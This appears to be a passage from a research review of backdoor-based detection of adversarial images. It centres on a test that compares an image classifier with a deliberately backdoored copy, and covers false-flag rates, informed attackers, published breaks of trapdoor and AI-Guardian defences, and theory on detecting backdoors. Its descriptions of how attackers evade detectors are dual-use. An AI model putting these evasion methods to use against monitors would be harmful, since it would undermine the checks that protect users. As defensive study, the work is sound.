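The detectors in *DeBackdoor*, TrojAI and the face-recognition study classify whole models, while the two-model test classifies single images. A false-positive rate of 0.5 for a whole-model detector means that it flagged half of the clean models as backdoored, which doesn't imply that the two-model test would flag half of all harmless images.

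A natural backdoor may cause no false flags, because g starts as a copy of f and inherits its weaknesses. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. It therefore labels a military base that has a pitch as a school. The backdoored copy would probably make the same mistake, so the two models would agree and the test would not flag the photograph. The test would flag it only if retraining had strengthened or weakened the association in the copy.

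The planted backdoor is a bigger problem because only g, the backdoored copy, has it. If the defender chose candles as her trigger, every photograph of a birthday cake might make the two models disagree. She should also be careful with labels such as 8 that the models easily give to many pictures. An attack that produces such a label may fool both models in the same way, and the test would miss it.

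The two-dimensional example showed that a good trigger uses a feature that varies little among natural inputs. Such a trigger may also require less retraining. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) shows that in logistic regression, a simple classifier, a small change to the parameters is enough to plant a strong trigger in a feature that hardly varies, such as a blank corner of the picture. But harmless pictures the defender hasn't seen may have something in that corner, and they could set off the test.

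### Images unlike the training data

A backdoor can change a model's answers to images unlike its training data, even if they don't contain the trigger. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use the term "blind spots" for regions where a backdoored classifier treats such images as if they belonged to its training data. They measure this by the classifier's highest class probability. With ten classes, they expect this probability to be about 10% for an unfamiliar image, because there is no good reason to prefer any label.

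The researchers first added known triggers to unfamiliar images, such as pictures of random noise. The highest probability rose much more in backdoored classifiers than in clean ones, whatever trigger they used. They then built a detector that doesn't need to know the trigger:

1. It takes clean training pictures and distorts them heavily enough that they no longer belong with the training data, although they still look similar to it. If no training pictures are available, it distorts pictures from another collection.
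2. It uses PGD to make a small change to each distorted picture x that raises the classifier's highest probability as far as possible. The result is x*.
3. It averages the increase over all the pictures:

S = average of [ max p(x*) − max p(x) ],

where max p is the highest class probability. If S is larger than one would expect from a clean classifier, the detector declares the model backdoored. To set the size of the change in step 2, the researchers worked out how far they had to move such pictures in a clean classifier before its highest probability averaged 50%.

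The detector classified 90.7% of models correctly when it had some clean training images and 79.4% when it had none. It worked better with images somewhat like the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has no fish class, images of fish were easier to push into a blind spot than handwritten digits.

If g has blind spots that f lacks, the two models may well give different labels to images in them. But Mirzaei and colleagues deliberately pushed their images towards the blind spots, so the experiments don't show how often a natural image, such as an ordinary chest X-ray, ends up in one.

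Unfamiliar images can cause false flags even without blind spots, because the two-model test compares only labels. If f gives "panda" 11% and "teapot" 10%, and g gives the reverse, the test flags the image even though both models have low confidence in their labels. Two models that picked one of ten labels independently and at random would disagree on 90% of such images. A model and its copy should agree far more often, but a defender would have to measure how often.

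Zhang and colleagues tested backdoored models on images of pure noise. Models they had trained from scratch were more than 95% confident about these images suspiciously often. Models they had made by retraining a clean one, as the defender makes g, were indistinguishable from clean models by this measure. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a copy may stay fairly close to the original even on very unfamiliar images. But the test compared only the models' confidence, so they may still have given different labels.

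### How many labels change after retraining

Two similar models also give different labels to many ordinary pictures. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 several times. Each run was right about 91.7% of the time, but two runs disagreed on about 8% of the test pictures. Runs that started from the same random parameters still disagreed on nearly 6%.

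The researchers then also gave every run the same pictures in the same order. On ordinary processors, the finished models were identical. On graphics processors, which do most neural-network training, they disagreed on 3.7% of pictures, because tiny differences in the calculations grew during training. The models disagreed more often on pictures they misclassified, but they also disagreed on some they usually got right.

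These networks went through a full training run, whereas g starts from the finished original. Zhang and colleagues come closer to the defender's situation because they planted backdoors in a CIFAR-10 model that was already trained. They then measured the correlation between the clean and backdoored models' correctness on individual clean images. With the full training set, clean accuracy barely changed, from 94.72% to 94.79%, but the correlation was only 0.739.

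If they scored each answer as 1 when it was right and 0 when it was wrong, it is possible to calculate how often only one of the models was right. For accuracies a and b and correlation r, the share is

a + b − 2 · [ ab + r · √( a(1 − a) · b(1 − b) ) ].

Exactly one of the two models was wrong on 2.6% of the pictures, and the two-model test would flag all of these. Both models were wrong on about another 3.9%, and the test would also flag any of those that they labeled differently. The false-flag rate on this test set would therefore be between 2.6% and 6.5%.

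The table gives the same calculation for other experiments. "Anchored" copies come from a method that Zhang and colleagues designed to keep a backdoored model's answers close to the original's.

| Data set and retraining | Only one model right, ordinary copy | Only one model right, anchored copy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full training set | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 640 pictures | 3.4% | 1.5% |
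| CIFAR-100, 640 pictures | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 640 pictures | 15.6% | 13.4% |

The high figures for TinyImageNet are partly due to damage to the copy, whose accuracy fell from 66.3% to 53.4% with ordinary retraining. Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain a copy without the trigger, so it's impossible to tell from these figures which effects come from retraining drift and which from learning the backdoor.

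### How many flags are attacks

A few false flags per hundred pictures may sound tolerable, but if attacks are rare, false flags will far outnumber real ones. Let q be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and r the false-flag rate. The share of flags that are attacks is then

dq / ( dq + r(1 − q) ).

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack and the test detects 95% of attacks. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the test catches 95 of them. The number of false flags depends on r:

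| False-flag rate | Attacks flagged | Natural inputs flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 2.6% | 95 | 2,597 | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Shan and colleagues and several others report their results at a false-flag rate of 5%. At that rate, an analyst would have to look through more than 50 flagged images to find one attack. At 2.6%, the lowest rate compatible with Zhang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 copy, the analyst would still have to look through about 28. For most flags to be real attacks, the false-flag rate would have to be slightly below 0.1%.

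Such low rates are hard to verify. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a copy with a false-flag rate of 0.01% would flag one of them on average. Even if it flagged none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%.

### Why the rate may be higher in use

A standard test set usually comes from the same collection as the training images, so it contains few of the unusual images that the models meet in use. Suppose that the test flags 0.1% of ordinary images and 40% of unusual ones, and that 1% of the natural images people send are unusual. The overall false-flag rate is then about 0.5%, and the share of flags that are attacks falls from 49% to 16%. Unusual images cause four fifths of the false flags, so a test set without them would underestimate the false-flag rate.

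Unusual images also tend to arrive together. After a snowstorm, thousands of cameras may send pictures of half-covered road signs within an hour. The defender could not reliably predict the number of flags in that hour from a rate averaged over a year.

Reese and colleagues show how an average can hide this kind of variation. They trained a classifier on satellite images in roughly 60 categories, and it was right 67% of the time overall. Its error rate for military facilities was very different for images taken between eight and nine in the morning than for those taken at other times. They had searched many time windows for the largest difference, but this one was too large for the search alone to plausibly explain. They measured one model's errors rather than disagreements between two, but disagreements may vary in the same way, since they are more common on images that models get wrong.

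Even within a single collection, the choice of test pictures can affect how much disagreement is measured. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that measured disagreement between models depended on which examples were in the test set, though its data were scientific measurements rather than photographs. A defender should measure false flags separately on several groups of pictures, including snow-covered signs, drawings and pictures of things the classifier has no label for.

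### Asking for more confidence

The simplest remedy is to flag a picture only if f and g disagree and both are confident. Bhojanapalli and colleagues define confidence as the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and link low confidence to more disagreement between models. Setting a minimum gap would remove many false flags on ambiguous digits and on X-rays for which both models have low confidence. It wouldn't remove the false flag on the panda beside the yellow sign, because f may choose "panda" and g "teapot", both with high confidence. An unfamiliar image in a blind spot could also still be flagged, since g may be confident there.

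The threshold also makes the test miss attacks that stop just past f's border, where f is unsure. We can roughly estimate the lost detections with a simplified case in which retraining moves g's border by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1, and the defender ignores any picture less than 0.5 from either border.

| Distance the attack continues past f's border | Caught without the threshold | Caught with the threshold |
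|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% |

In this model, the test is equally likely to flag a natural image and an attack that lie at the same distance from f's decision boundary. The threshold therefore improves the test only if attacks tend to lie further from the boundary than the natural images that cause disagreements.

### Keeping the copy close to the original

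The defender can also reduce drift while she retrains g. Zhang and colleagues' anchoring method adds a penalty whenever the copy's scores on clean pictures move away from the original's. For one picture, the penalty is

Σᵢ ( sᵢ* − sᵢ )²,

where sᵢ is the original's score for class i, before it becomes a probability, and sᵢ* is the copy's. The training process minimises a weighted average of this penalty and the usual training error. On CIFAR-10 with the full training set, anchoring reduced the share of pictures on which only one model was right from 2.6% to 1.7%, while the trigger's success rate stayed above 99%.

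Adversarial inputs probably transfer more easily to the anchored copy, because anchoring makes the two models more alike, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. In the simplified case, halving the standard deviation of the border's movement reduces the share of attacks caught at a distance of 1 from 16% to 2%. Anchoring should weaken detection less when the attacker searches g and runs into the backdoor, because the backdoor remains strong.

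### Several copies with different triggers

A defender could plant a different trigger in each of several copies and flag an image only if at least two copies disagree with the original model. A yellow sign would then set off only the copy whose trigger is a yellow square, so the defender would not flag the image.

Suppose each copy catches 60% of attacks and flags 3% of natural pictures, and the copies' errors are independent. If the defender uses three copies and flags an image when at least two disagree with f, she catches 65% of attacks and flags 0.26% of natural pictures, which is better than one copy on both counts.

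The copies' errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because every copy starts from f. A digit close to f's decision boundary may therefore change its label in all of them. Wang and colleagues' results with misclassified CIFAR-10 images suggest that adding more copies would not make such images look less like attacks.

How the defender trains the copies may matter more than how many she has. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* compares several ways to make predictions more stable. Bagging, which trains models on different random samples of the data and combines their answers, reduced disagreement in every data split tested. Combining models that differed only in their random starting points did not reduce it consistently. Retraining each copy on a different sample of pictures might therefore help, although the study involved no images or backdoors.

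Requiring two copies to disagree with f would also tend to miss the attacks that only the planted backdoor can catch, because there is no particular reason to expect an attack that enters one copy's trigger region to set off another copy with a different trigger. The rule would still catch attacks that fail to transfer to several copies, but the defender may not need a backdoor for those. If she instead flags a picture whenever any copy disagrees, she catches both kinds of attack but also gets every copy's false flags.

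### Using the control copy as a filter

The control copy g0 can also help filter flags. The defender would flag a picture only if g differs from f while g0 agrees with f. If g0 also differs from f, she attributes the disagreement to retraining and lets the picture pass.

| Picture | f | g0 | g | Two-model test | With the g0 filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda beside a yellow sign | panda | panda | teapot | Flagged | Flagged |
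| Ambiguous digit, both copies have drifted | 4 | 9 | 9 | Flagged | Passed |
| Ambiguous digit, only g has drifted | 4 | 4 | 9 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Attack on f that fools neither copy | gibbon | panda | panda | Flagged | Passed |
| Attack on g that sets off the backdoor | panda | panda | teapot | Flagged | Flagged |

The filter removes only some of the false flags on ambiguous images, because g will sometimes change a label that g0 doesn't. If each copy had an independent 50% chance of changing a borderline digit's label, the filter would reduce the flag rate for such digits from 50% to 25%. Using several control copies, and letting an image pass if any of them disagrees with f, would reduce the rate further.

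The number of attacks the filter misses depends on which model answers users. When f does, most attackers will look for inputs that fool f, and many of the attacks that the plain test catches will fool f but neither copy. The filter lets all of these through. With several control copies, it would also let through attacks that fool some of the copies but not others. When g answers users, the filter misses far fewer of the attacks that the plain test catches, because it still flags those that set off the backdoor in g and leave f and g0 unaffected.

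The yellow sign and the attack on the backdoor produce the same labels in all three models, so no rule based on these labels can tell the two apart, no matter how many control copies the defender adds. She would have to look at the picture itself, where a yellow sign is easy to see, or choose a trigger that natural pictures are less likely to contain.

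## Attackers who know about the test

Most attackers so far have tried to fool a classifier without knowing that a second model was checking it. *RAID* (2020) calls such an attacker a static adversary, and one who knows about the detector an adaptive adversary.

### Four levels of knowledge

An adaptive attacker may have heard only the general idea of the two-model test, or she may have both models on her own computer.

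| What the attacker has | What she must achieve | What the defender is relying on |
|---|---|---|
| The model that answers users, but no idea that a test exists | A wrong answer from that model | Attacks land where the two models differ |
| The original, f, and the idea of the test, but not the copy | A wrong answer from f that a copy she has never seen will repeat | She can't guess where the models agree |
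| Access to the combined system through queries | A wrong answer that raises no flag | She can't find out by trial and error |
| Both models | A small change that gives both models the same wrong label | Few such changes exist, or they are too large to be useful |

Feldsar and colleagues' informed attacker was at the second level, and she got a quarter to a third of her attacks past a comparison of labels. An attacker who can send queries learns more, because if she knows f's label for a picture and the picture passes, she can infer that g gave the same label.

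Shan and colleagues distinguish a "skilled" adversary, who knows that the model contains trapdoors but not what they look like, from an "oracle", who knows every trigger and its signature. Both have the trapdoored model. In the two-model test, an attacker at the second level doesn't have the backdoored copy, so she knows less than either of them.

An informed attacker can also target the test instead of the classifier. If she knows that the trigger is a yellow square, she can stick yellow squares on a hundred road signs, so that every passing car sends the defender a false alarm. A real attack could easily go unnoticed among the false alarms.

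### Mistakes that both models share

An attacker with both models needs only one input on which they make the same mistake. Let c(f) be the size of the smallest change that makes f give a wrong label, and c(f, g) the size of the smallest change that makes f and g give the same wrong label. The second can't be smaller than the first. If f answers users, the test raises the attacker's cost by

c(f, g) − c(f),

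and it stops her only if c(f, g) is more than she can afford.

In the two-dimensional example, this difference is zero, because the ordinary route fools both models with a change of size 1. If g answers users and the threshold is 0.2, the test only offsets the backdoor's effect of making g easier to fool. Fooling g alone takes a change of 0.44 and fooling both models takes 1, but fooling f already took 1 before the defender planted the backdoor.

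Real copies are less tidy, but several studies suggest that retraining leaves many weaknesses in place. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) found that, on average, 78.57% of the inputs that fooled a published text model also fooled models retrained from it. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) found that a pre-trained image model and its retrained versions had more similar activations on adversarial images than on clean ones. Methods that retrain only a small part of the model kept the two closer together.

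An attacker may not need access to f or g if f is built on a publicly available network, because g is then built on the same network. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports more than 20,000 comparisons of image classifiers built on such networks. Attacks computed from the public network alone were nearly as effective as attacks by someone with full access to the finished classifier.

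In Shan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, attacks computed on clean models rarely transferred to trapdoored ones. But a transfer rate describes attacks that weren't designed to fool both models. Suppose 1,000 different small changes would make f mislabel a panda, and 30 of them would make g give the same wrong label. An attacker who picks one without knowing about g has a 3% chance of passing the test, while an attacker with both models can choose any of the 30. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which found that shared pre-training was strongly associated with transfer, also cautions that a low transfer rate may reflect a poorly matched pair of models rather than a robust target.

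The defender could train both models on attacked pictures to make each harder to fool. This should raise c(f), but it may also give the models more mistakes in common. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no similarity between the weaknesses of ordinary classifiers, but a consistent similarity between those of classifiers trained on attacks, even when their designs differed.

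### When agreement is expensive

The second model makes the attack harder when the changes to the picture that fool f conflict with those that fool g. The attacker must then make a larger change, accept a different wrong label, or search for longer. This matters most if she is already tightly constrained, for example because she needs one particular label or can send only a few queries.

How much the models have to agree on also matters. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compared two models that find cars, people and other objects in street scenes. One draws boxes around the objects and the other traces their outlines. It scored how often both found the same kind of object in the same place, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The score averaged 0.91 on clean pictures and about 0.1 when an attacker had targeted only the first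 model.

An attacker who aimed for agreement raised the score to 0.52. The detector's AUROC against this attack was still 0.95, although the attack almost completely disabled both models. However, this attacker had to make the models agree on many objects at once, while an attacker facing the two-model test needs agreement on only one label. Chen and colleagues also tried only informed attacks of their own design, and someone else might find a better one.

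Limits on queries can help too. A "stateful" detector stores earlier queries and checks for the long runs of similar pictures that a trial-and-error search produces. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two attacks on an older stateful detector succeeded 35% and 55% of the time on ImageNet, and needed about 23,000 and 41,000 queries per success. Neither succeeded against the paper's new detector. An attack designed to evade such detectors succeeded only by adding so much noise that the researchers considered the attack pointless. A defender could combine this monitoring with the two-model test, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who has both models and can search without sending any queries.

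### A retrained copy under informed attack

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report the closest experiment to the two-model test under informed attack. They keep a classifier fixed, copy it, and retrain the copy as a "verifier". The verifier learns to recover the correct labels of pictures altered to mislead both models, and it contains no backdoor. The system rejects a picture if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label.

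The attackers knew both models and the rejection rule. The table shows how many of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. The verifier wrongly rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean pictures. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

| Limit on the attacker's change | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour value, by at most 8/255 (three attacks) | 57–58% | 56–57% | 51% |
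| Overall size of the change (one attack) | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The verifier had trained only on attacks with the first kind of limit, and it was almost useless against attacks with the second kind on two of the three data sets. It still did much better than four detectors that used only the classifier's own outputs or activations. Those detectors missed at least 97% of the attacks aimed at them under the first limit.

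Vashagh and Razavi-Far also retrained a CIFAR-10 verifier without any attacked pictures, which makes it very similar to the control copy, g0. The share of attacks that passed rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The AUROC was below 1%, so the verifier supported the classifier's wrong labels more strongly than the labels of nearly all clean pictures. Retraining drift therefore offers almost no protection against an attacker who has both models. Nobody has tested whether a planted trigger would do better, and there is little reason to expect it to, because an attacker can look for shared mistakes at ordinary decision boundaries, far from the trigger.

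Training on attacks made the verifier less accurate on clean pictures. It labeled 85.7% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the classifier labeled 93.4% correctly. The two must have disagreed on at least 7.7% of these pictures, and simply comparing labels would have wrongly flagged every one of those as adversarial.

### Informed attacks on trapdoors

Besides measuring transfer, Shan and colleagues tested several countermeasures themselves. They ran Neural Cleanse, which looks for backdoors by searching for labels that behave unusually. In models with a trapdoor for every label, it found none of the trapdoors. Its developers acknowledge that it fails when more than 36% of labels have a backdoor. Two attacks designed to avoid the trapdoors were largely ineffective.

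The defence did much worse in outside tests. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced the baseline version's detection rate to 0% at a false-positive rate of 10%.

Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness. The defender compares a random selection of neurons instead of all the activations just before the model's last step. The selection can span several layers and change while the system is running. They also planted several trapdoors for each label. In tests on digits, Carlini's attacks succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the baseline version and about 40% of the time when the defender used only 5% of the neurons. Adding trapdoors alone made little difference. Shan and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and Carlini didn't analyse the amended version.

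Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, later reported an attack success rate above 99.9% even at a 50% false-positive rate, but their table gives 100% at a 5% false-positive rate and 92% to 93% at 50%. The defence they describe includes a random choice of neurons, but that form of randomness doesn't seem to have protected it. However, their attacker had access to the detector, which Shan and colleagues assume the defender can keep secret.

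These attacks targeted a check on one model's activations, but they also weaken the two-model test. They show that an attacker who has a trapdoored model can get the label she wants with an input that doesn't resemble the trapdoor. An attacker who avoids g's trigger region has to use g's ordinary weaknesses, many of which g inherited from f, so the two models are more likely to agree on her input.

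AI-Guardian uses a planted backdoor differently. The defender attaches the trigger to every incoming picture, which makes the model swap each label for another according to a secret code that the defender then reverses. The backdoor is meant to override whatever the attacker has done to the picture. Zhu, Zhang and Chen, in *AI-Guardian*, report that it reduced attack success from 97.3% to 3.2%. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, attacked the defense and reduced its robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. Its designers acknowledged that the attack worked.

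### Secrecy, random triggers and replacement

Zhu and colleagues list the need to keep the trigger secret as a limitation of their method. Carlini applies a stricter standard from an earlier checklist, under which an attacker who can query the system must not be able to learn anything about the secret. The two-model test fails this standard whenever an attacker can see which pictures it flags, because she learns something about g from each result. The defender could protect the secret better by returning f's answer as usual and recording the disagreement privately, but users would still receive the wrong answers.

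Even if g and the yellow square stay completely secret, f still has the same weaknesses. An attacker who has f can look for large, reliable mistakes that any similar copy is likely to repeat.

Random triggers have the same limitation. If the defender draws each trigger at random, an attacker can't use a published example to learn how to avoid it. But if her attack doesn't go near any trigger region, the choice of trigger makes no difference.

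Choosing at random between several copies, or between sets of neurons, can make the result of a single attempt harder to predict, but an attacker may try again. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of passing, three attempts would give her a 78% chance of at least one success, and five a 92% chance. Randomness therefore helps more if the defender responds to the first flag, for example by blocking the account. Blocking is less attractive if most flags come from harmless users.

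Replacing the copy regularly makes a stolen copy out of date, along with anything an attacker has learned about the old trigger. Shan and colleagues suggest resetting the trapdoor and the detector if either is compromised. But the new copy also starts from f, so an attack that relied on a mistake shared by f and the old g may well work on the new one. To remove the shared mistakes, the defender would have to change f too, or use a second model that isn't a copy. She also has to replace the copy faster than the attacker can learn about it. The few hundred queries that Feldsar and colleagues' informed attacker needed for a digit would take only minutes if the attacker's queries weren't limited. After each replacement, the defender has to measure the false-flag rate again.

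### What a convincing evaluation must include

Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that researchers should attack each detector directly, include attacks it wasn't trained on, check that every attack stays within its limits, and report how often the attacks fool the classifier. Otherwise, a detector can look effective only because the attack was weak.

Carlini found signs that the attacks in AI-Guardian's published evaluation were weak. They reportedly succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image. That attacker could paste in a different object, so almost every attack should have worked. On digits, the success rate of one attack fell from 20% to below 10% when the researchers allowed a larger change. A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so a well-designed attack shouldn't do worse.

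The evaluation must also state exactly what the attacker doesn't know. *GeoDetect* (2026), for instance, includes a test in which the attacker knows the model, the type of detector, its score and how the defender sets the threshold, but not which clean pictures the detector uses for comparison. If the defence uses randomness, the evaluation should let the attacker prepare for many possible random choices rather than only one.

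*A Few Large Shifts* reports separately how often an attack fools the classifier, how often those successful attacks evade the detector, and how often an attack does both. When attackers knew about the detector, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% at a 5% false-positive rate. The paper also tests an attack that doesn't use gradients, because a defence can appear strong just by making its gradients hard to follow.

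In the most important experiment for the two-model test, the attacker would have both f and g and would search directly for an input on which they make the same mistake. The experimenter would then repeat the search with g0 in place of g, at the same false-flag rate, and once more with f alone. If the attacker needed a larger change to fool f and g than to fool f and g0, the planted backdoor would have made the attack harder. The comparison with f alone would show how much harder the whole test had made it. The experimenter should use more than one kind of limit on the change, since Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier did much worse under one kind than the other.

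Someone other than the designers should also attack the system. Carlini's first attack on the trapdoor defense used the same formulation as one that its designers, Shan and colleagues, had already tried without success, and he couldn't explain why his version worked and theirs didn't. He went from first looking at the code to the final break in two and a half hours.

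## What theory says about telling planted from natural behaviour

A mathematical result can cover every backdoor of a certain kind, or every attacker with limited computing time, whereas an experiment covers only the backdoors and attacks that someone tried. Most of the theory concerns hostile backdoors, which an attacker plants and a defender tries to find. In the two-model test, the defender plants the backdoor, so some of the theoretical limits don't apply to her and others take a different form.

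### Triggers that pass for ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without some assumption about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already in the data. They consider a defender who wants to remove any pictures an attacker may have altered from a training set before she trains a model on it. Many defences look for outliers, a method from robust statistics. Statisticians who use this method assume they know roughly how the unaltered data are distributed, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

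They support this claim with examples rather than a proof. In one, they pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". A model trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. In another, they left the training set unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a model answer "tennis ball".

There is no general way to tell planted behaviour from natural behaviour. A set of pictures in which an attacker pasted hats onto cats could be identical to one from cat owners who like hats. An algorithm that sees only the pictures and labels must treat both sets the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

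Existing defences therefore depend on assumptions, stated or not. Some assume that triggered pictures form a separate group in the model's activations, others that the trigger is small or that training on the altered pictures reduces accuracy on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues point to attacks that violate each of these assumptions.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as "contains a hat". Let a(k) measure how firmly, on average, a model gives pictures with the feature their training label, when exactly k of the pictures it trained on had that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such picture:

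s(k) = a(k + 1) − a(k).

One extra training photograph of a rare dog breed can greatly improve a model's answers for that breed, while one extra photograph with grass in it changes little. A feature is strong when one more example of it has a large effect like this. A working trigger must be strong at some value of k, the number of training pictures that contain it, because a model that has seen none of the altered pictures ignores the trigger and a model that has seen all of them responds to it. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger rather than that feature.

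Under this assumption, detection becomes possible again. Khaddaj and colleagues also assume that a linear formula can predict a model's answers from the list of pictures it trained on. They prove that the triggered pictures are the only solution to an optimisation problem if the trigger is stronger than every equally common feature by a large enough margin. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they approximate it. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they removed the 10% of training pictures that looked most suspicious and trained a new model. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 20% to 85%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than two percentage points.

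The assumption failed in one of their eight experiments. They estimated strength by training 100,000 models on random halves of the training set, and in this experiment each half already contained so many triggered pictures that one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the AUROC for finding triggered pictures was 60.9%. When the models were trained on random samples of 30% instead, the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

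A defender who plants her own backdoor doesn't need the strongest-feature assumption, because she knows the trigger, the planted label and every training picture she altered. Finding the altered pictures is a problem only when an attacker planted the backdoor.

She has no such knowledge about the pictures users send. If her trigger is a hat, she still has to assume that natural pictures rarely contain anything that g treats as a hat. Because she chose the trigger, she can partly check this by searching a large collection of pictures for hats, but she can't search as easily for everything else in the trigger region.

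### A game with a randomly drawn trigger

Khaddaj and colleagues look for altered training pictures. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives as an input, which is closer to the two-model test. They describe the problem as a game in which all functions output 0 or 1 and belong to a fixed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

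1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function, f.
2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, g, from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or g with x*, each with probability one half, and must tell which she has.

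The defender can read the full description of the function and use it to label as many random inputs as she likes.

The attacker must choose f before the trigger x* is drawn at random, because otherwise defence can be impossible even in very simple classes. Suppose that every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* in advance, she could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and a g that outputs 1 on another input chosen at random. Whether the defender received f or g, the input that came with it would be unrelated to the one where the function outputs 1, so the defender could only guess.

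How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. For example, the class of functions that output 1 for numbers above some cut-off and 0 otherwise has a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either label, depending on the cut-off, but no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

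Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning against the strongest attacker is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) ),

where Θ(VC · ε) stands for VC · ε times a factor that stays between two fixed constants. She can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

To do so, she tries to work out how f would have labelled the suspicious input. She labels a small random sample of other inputs with the function she received, then uses a learning algorithm to predict the missing label from them. At least four times out of five, a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs contains none on which f and g differ, so the prediction usually reflects f even when she holds g. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from her function's label for the suspicious input, she declares that input a trigger. With the constants in the proof, her chance of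 losing is at most about 15 · VC · ε, which is 1.5% for a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million.

The proof that no defender can do much better uses a set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The attacker changes the label of one of these inputs. Because the class allows every combination, the changed function looks as normal as the original.

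The two-model defender has both functions, so she can win this game every time by comparing f and g on the input, whatever the VC dimension. Sampling and voting only estimate an answer that she can read directly from f. The VC limit therefore applies to defenders who have a single model and no trustworthy original.

Winning the game isn't enough to catch adversarial inputs, though. The game's rules require the attacker to submit an input on which f and g differ. In the two-model test, an attacker who wants a wrong answer can instead submit a picture on which f and g are wrong in the same way.

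If the distribution describes natural inputs, ε is an upper limit on the test's false-flag rate, which is how often f and g disagree on those inputs. For Zhang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 copy, that rate was at least 2.6%, so 1/ε was at most about 38. An image network can give every combination of labels to far more than 38 pictures, so the theorem gives almost no guarantee to someone who has only such a copy.

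This can work in the defender's favour, because an attacker who has g but not f faces much the same problem as the defender in the game when she tries to tell whether her picture lies in the trigger region. If she also has f, she can compare the models herself.

### When computing time is limited

The learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders who must finish in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They prove that a polynomial-time defence exists for every class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples. The reverse doesn't hold in general, so defending a class can be easier than learning it.

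An efficient defence is impossible for general programs of moderate size under the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert and that programs can be obfuscated. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from.

In the proof, f is an obfuscated program whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. To build g, the attacker removes the part of the key that determines the answer on x* and writes in the opposite answer. Without that part, the correct answer on x* looks random, so the defender can't see that g's answer is wrong. The obfuscation hides the fact that g treats x* as a special case. The defender therefore has only a negligible advantage over guessing. A defender with both programs could detect the difference by comparing their outputs on x*, the only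 input where they differ.

Decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, are far easier to defend. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests an input goes through before the tree gives an answer, and treat the input as suspicious if the count is very high. A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires a deep endpoint in f or in g, and random inputs rarely reach one. An endpoint 20 tests deep covers about one input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches an endpoint 20 or more tests deep.

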